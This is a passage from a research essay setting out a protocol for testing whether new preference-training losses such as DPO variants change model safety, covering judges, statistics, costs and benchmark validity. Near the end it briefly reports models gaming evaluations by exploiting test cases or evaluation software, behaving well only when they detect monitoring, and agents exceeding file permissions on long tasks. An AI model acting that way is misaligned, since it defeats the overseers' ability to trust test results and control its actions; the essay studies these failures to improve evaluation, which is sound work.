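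The choice of loss sometimes affects safety much less than the data does. In the sycophancy results, the choice of pairs mattered far more than the choice of loss. In the DataAdvisor results, the two effects were closer in size. Preference training that included safety data lowered LLaMA's rate of harmful answers by at least 45 points with every method, but the choice among DPO, KTO and ORPO made a further difference of up to 43 points.

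A decisive experiment would cross several losses with several preference datasets and train every combination with a few random seeds. For each loss $l$ and dataset $d$, researchers could then divide the rate of harmful answers into four parts:

$$H_{l,d} = \mu + a_l + b_d + c_{l,d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, $a_l$ is the effect of the loss, $b_d$ is the effect of the data and $c_{l,d}$ is their interaction. In the invented example at the start of this section, the average is 14.5%. Loss A adds 7 points, pairs of two refusals add 10.5, and the combination adds 8, which gives 40%. If, for every loss and dataset, $a_l$ and $c_{l,d}$ were no larger than the variation between random seeds, authors would have a good argument for leaving safety tests to the people who build the datasets.

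The datasets should include UltraFeedback, pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, and pairs of two refusals, because the loss may matter much more for some than for others. Within each comparison, the starting model, SFT data, number of training examples, test prompts and judge should stay the same, and every loss should get the same number of tuning runs.

Even with equal tuning, researchers who choose each loss's settings by win rate may end up with a small $\beta$ for one loss and a large $\beta$ for another. A difference in safety could then come from how far each model drifted from the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot answer quality against KL divergence, which measures this drift. Plotting the rate of harmful answers in the same way would show whether one loss is safer than another at the same amount of drift.

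## What a sufficient evaluation would contain

Academic groups that propose a new loss usually train DPO and several rival methods for comparison, so they already have most of the models a safety evaluation needs. The protocol below is for a paper that compares a new loss with DPO and one close competitor, using models with about 8 billion parameters.

### Fixing the claim before testing

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform, then specify the threat, the relevant capability and the threshold for concern before they see any results. This is practitioners' advice drawn from cybersecurity, and experiments have not yet validated it, but it suits DPO variants well.

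A sufficient evaluation would help a developer decide whether to use the new loss instead of DPO. The researchers could commit in advance to calling it "no less safe than DPO" only if they can rule out a rise of more than 3 percentage points in either the attack success rate or over-refusal. Without such a rule, they could run many comparisons and report only the flattering ones. Thirty independent comparisons between two equally safe models would produce 1.5 statistically significant differences on average at the usual 5% level.

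### Which models to train

A sufficient evaluation would include scores for the starting model as well as the trained ones, because a score for the finished model alone doesn't show what preference training changed. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 3 7B before and after DPO and found that its compliance with harmful role-play requests rose from 39.3% to 70.0%.

A sufficient evaluation would use each loss to train two starting models. The first should already refuse most harmful requests, and training it on UltraFeedback would show whether it still refuses them afterward. The second should have had SFT without safety data. Training it on UltraFeedback mixed with pairs that contrast refusals with harmful answers would show how well each loss teaches a model to refuse. A loss may do well on one test and badly on the other, as the mixed results for losses with an SFT term suggest.

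Every loss should get the same number of tuning runs, for example four values of $\beta$ (or its nearest equivalent) at each of three learning rates. The researchers can choose the final settings by win rate, as most developers would, but they should also run a short safety test at every setting to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of $\beta$.

### What to test

The final models need a larger set of tests:

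| Test | Prompts | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 requests, each in a plain and a disguised version | 1,000 |
| Matched harmless requests | Two for each harmful request | 1,000 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in an unfamiliar setting | 500 of each | 1,000 |
| Honesty under pressure | 500 facts, with up to six prompts each | Up to 3,000 |

The harmless requests should share words and style with the harmful ones, to catch models that only react to alarming language. XSTest and OR-Bench can supply many of these harmless requests. To test honesty, the researchers could use examples from MASK, which scores honesty separately from knowledge.

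A sufficient evaluation would include an unfamiliar setting, such as another language, a long conversation or a task with tools. This matters because safety data and safety tests often come from the same collection. For instance, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model on prompts from WildJailbreak's training set and testing it on WildJailbreak's evaluation set. Such a test shows whether the model learned what it was trained on, but Janiak and colleagues found much larger differences between loss functions on unfamiliar prompts.

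### Judges and the people who check them

At least two judges should label the answers, and neither should have helped to label the training pairs. Feuer and colleagues observe that varying the judge isn't yet standard practice. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, the Qwen3Guard developers used a large Qwen3 model and the WildGuard classifier as judges instead of Qwen3Guard, their own safety classifier, to avoid rewarding a model for exploiting Qwen3Guard. They also reported refusal rates and general ability scores alongside the safety results.

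Judging errors matter most for the safest models. If a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, then a model with a true rate of harmful answers $p$ will have a measured rate of

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the true rate $p$ is 2%, and the judge catches 95% of harmful answers ($s$) but also flags 2.3% of safe ones ($f$), the false-alarm rate that Guan and colleagues found. The measured rate, $sp + f(1-p)$, is then 4.2%, and more than half of the flagged answers are safe. If people have estimated $s$ and $f$, the researchers can calculate $p$ from the measured rate.

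Two people should read all the flagged answers from the safest models and a random sample of the rest. A few dozen answers are not enough. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's labels for mental-health conversations with an expert's on 30 items and found 77% exact agreement. With so few items, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

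The readers should work independently, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect between them and the judge. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an automatic procedure for judging ordinary instruction following agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (67%).

### How many prompts

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For refusals, the basic calculation is short. If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ harmless prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

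$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An over-refusal rate of 10% measured on 250 prompts, the number of safe prompts in XSTest, has a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points. For the difference between two such models, measured independently, the margin is 5.3 points. The 3-point rise in over-refusal that DOG-DPO caused in a Llama model on XSTest is well within that margin.

Researchers can do better if both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are difficult for almost any model, and comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels out this shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible. Here is an invented result for 250 harmless prompts:

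| | New loss refuses | New loss answers |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO refuses** | 20 | 5 |
| **DPO answers** | 15 | 210 |

The DPO model refuses 25 prompts (10%) and the new model 35 (14%), so the difference is 4 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a margin of 5.7 points, which includes the possibility of no difference at all. A paired comparison depends only on the prompts that the models treat differently. If $b$ is the number that only the new model refuses and $c$ the number that only the DPO model refuses, the margin is

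$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 15$ and $c = 5$, this comes to 3.5 points, so the same answers now give fairly good evidence that the new loss increases over-refusal. Authors should publish the result for every prompt, because later researchers can't make a paired comparison from two percentages.

Even with pairing, 250 prompts are too few to detect small differences. A simplified version of Miller's formula for planning an experiment gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ four times out of five as roughly $7.85\,d/\delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of prompts that the two models treat differently. If $d$ is 8%, as in the example, detecting a difference of 3 points requires about 700 prompts. With 250, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 5 points. The suite above has 1,000 matched harmless prompts for this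 reason.

An evaluation needs many prompts to detect rare failures. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 in a test, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A perfect score on 300 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts. If only 30 of the 300 prompts concern self-harm, a perfect score on them is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% in that category.

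These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but disguised versions of the same request are not. Suppose researchers write 100 harmful requests and disguise each in ten ways. If a model responds the same way to all ten versions of each request, the 1,000 answers provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin of error at a 10% rate is 5.9 points instead of 1.9. In one reading test whose questions come in groups, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

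Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces random variation without hiding the risk. Miller advises against reducing it by making the model always give its most probable answer, because this changes the behaviour under test. A model that gives instructions for a poison three times out of ten might then refuse every time, although a user who asked repeatedly would soon get the instructions.

### Showing that nothing got worse

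To claim that a new loss function does not harm safety, authors have to set a limit in advance on how much a safety measure may worsen, then show that the whole plausible range of the change lies below it. Finding no significant difference is not enough. If over-refusal rises by 1 point with a margin of error of 5.3 points, the true rise could be more than 6 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to look for changes in a model's behaviour. It also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero, so any difference the procedure finds means something is wrong with the test. This check takes little effort and seems worthwhile, since the paper cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

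### How many training runs

Testing on more prompts can't correct for luck in training. Two runs with the same loss and settings can produce different models because of random choices such as the order of the examples. Suppose three runs give over-refusal rates of 8%, 10% and 15%. The average is 11%, but its margin of error is about 9 points. Five runs with the same spread would cut the margin to about 4.5 points, partly because more runs give a better estimate of the spread.

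Five runs per loss is therefore a sensible minimum, though five can detect only fairly large effects if the runs vary this much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which applies multilingual safety training to Olmo-3-7B with SFT and DPO, reports uncertainty ranges for its scores but uses one fixed seed, so the ranges can't show how much the scores would change if the model were trained again.

### What it would cost

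Training would use most of the computing time. It is commonly estimated to take six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, plus two for the reference model. UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs contain 120,000 answers. Assuming 500 tokens for each answer and its prompt, one DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or 8.5 hours on an A100 running at 40% of its top speed. Allowing twenty hours is cautious, since real runs are often less efficient.

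Fees for the six-model comparison mentioned earlier were at most $90. If all of that went on Arena-Hard, which needs 1,000 judgements per model, each judgement cost about 1.5 cents. The estimates below also assume a rental price of $2 per A100 hour, with five hours for a full set of test answers and one hour for a short set.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 102 runs: two starting models, three losses, 12 tuning runs and five final runs each | 2,040 A100 hours, $4,080 |
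| Generating test answers | Full tests of 32 models and short tests of 72 | 232 A100 hours, $464 |
| One commercial judge | 192,000 judgements | $2,880 |
| Human checks | 1,000 answers, two readers, one minute each | 33 hours of reading |

The total is about $7,400. A free classifier can act as the other judge and label all the short tests. A careful comparison of win rates would need most of the training runs anyway, so the safety tests would add roughly $3,300 and a few days of reading. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they suggest that a group able to tune three losses properly can also afford to test them for safety.

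The same protocol would be far too expensive for the largest open models. The Tülu 3 developers needed 256 processors running in parallel to train their 405-billion-parameter version, and they report that the cost limited how much they could tune it.

### What open developers already report

Some developers who use DPO already do part of this. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports safety results after SFT, after DPO and for the final model, using a suite carried over from OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Readers can see what changed during DPO, which most papers proposing a variant don't show. They can't tell whether another loss would have done better, because that would require training the model again with other methods, which a developer releasing a model has little reason to do.

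*Tulu 3* adds a useful safeguard against over-tuning. Its developers made their decisions using one set of tests, then checked the models on a second set they had kept aside. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4%, but on a new version with different instructions it scored 24.3%. The new instructions may be harder, although the developers suspect that models in general have overfitted to the original test. The second set had no safety test, so the developers couldn't check their safety results in the same way.

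Another of their experiments shows why general tests can't replace safety tests. When they removed the safety examples from the SFT data, the average score on five general skills fell only from 64.1 to 63.7, and the average on the second set fell from 29.9 to 29.7. A developer who looked only at those averages would have seen almost no sign that the safety data was missing.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

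Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed it, with every benchmark arranged so that higher scores mean safer behaviour:

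| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising right and wrong) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Three tests of adversarial prompts | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* reports that scores on about half of the benchmarks it examined correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The findings are a good reason to leave TruthfulQA out of the protocol. They also weaken any claim that a higher MT-Bench score shows a model is safer.

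The way researchers measure calibration matters too. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. For a model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time, it is

$$\underbrace{(0.7-0.9)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{0.7 \times 0.3}_{\text{uncertainty left}} = 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25$$

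A model that was right 95% of the time could have the same 20-point gap and still score 0.09, because the other part of the score shrinks as accuracy rises.

The objection is weaker when every model in a comparison starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same pairs, because the models then don't differ in size or pretraining. Ren, Basart and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant helps, but warn that later researchers tend to ignore such rules. Preference training can also change capability, as when mathematics scores fell after SimPO and other methods. Authors should therefore report general ability alongside safety, so that readers can see whether the two changed together.

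### What the benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on binary proportions, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Fixed data was used in 89% of the benchmarks, and 68% tested single messages. The researchers treat these counts as indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand.

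They also report that only 34% of the benchmarks explicitly specified the risks they uncovered. This is better evidence that benchmark developers often do not describe the limits of their tests than that the other 66% never stated what risk they test. The figure comes from a passage about documenting blind spots, and its examples include data contamination and task complexity.

A binary count treats an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as equal failures, though it is often adequate for comparing two losses on the same prompts. Reporting each category of harm separately can reduce this problem and let readers allow for how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, they give refusal rates of 97.8% for self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content, categories that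 make up 0.05% and 5.93% of real conversations.

Those inputs imply about one unrefused request in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. The paper's table instead gives about one in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The method also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, including safe and supportive replies. It ignores severity too, although unrefused requests about self-harm may be the more serious problem even if they are rare.

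### When a test becomes a target

If reviewers required every paper to report the same safety suite, researchers would start to tune for it, some of them unintentionally, by keeping the version of a loss that happened to score best. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, see the same pattern in benchmarks and in preference training, where optimising a score that stands in for something harder to measure exposes the difference between the two. They present this as a framework for organising the evidence, not as proof that all such failures have one cause.

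Their proposals include tests that change over time, fixed versions of models and judges, and a preset number of attack attempts. They also advise against combining capability, safe behaviour and openness about testing into a single score. For DPO variants, a practical compromise would be to keep half of the suite fixed, so that results from different years remain comparable, and have an independent group replace the other half each year. Authors would see the new prompts only after choosing their settings. If a loss did much better on the fixed half than on the new one, some of its score would probably come from tuning.

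Researchers could start optimising for a safety suite, but they already optimise for win rates, so this risk doesn't justify continuing to rely on win rates. Even an overused suite would show if a training loss made a model refuse half as many dangerous requests.

### What small models cannot show

Some failures require abilities that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models, in which models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. They also discuss studies that compare models' behaviour with and without monitoring. A model that can detect a test could behave well only during the test. A small model that behaves the same in both conditions may not have detected the difference.

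Long tasks present a similar difficulty. Suppose a model has a day's worth of programming to do and permission to change files in only one folder. It has a reason to exceed that permission only when it meets an obstacle that it could get around by changing something elsewhere. A small model may get stuck long before that point, in which case the absence of violations would reflect a lack of skill. Researchers should therefore count violations as a share of the runs that reached such an obstacle, not of all runs.

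Other findings do carry over to larger models. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that OLMo 2, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, almost never complied with plain harmful requests but often did when the prompt also contained distracting material. In the larger model, the distracting material raised compliance from near zero to 25%. Tests on small models may underestimate sycophancy in larger ones, since Ren, Basart and colleagues found more of it in more capable models.

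The developers of the largest models are best placed to run the remaining tests because they have the checkpoints from before and after preference training. Outside evaluators such as METR could also run the tests if developers gave them both checkpoints. Whoever ran the tests would give each checkpoint the same long tasks with the same written limits, and vary whether the setting looked like a test. Comparing losses at that scale would mean repeating the preference training for each loss, and few developers would pay to do that for a dozen variants. They could instead repeat it with DPO and the one or two losses that differed most from DPO in the 8-billion-parameter experiments.
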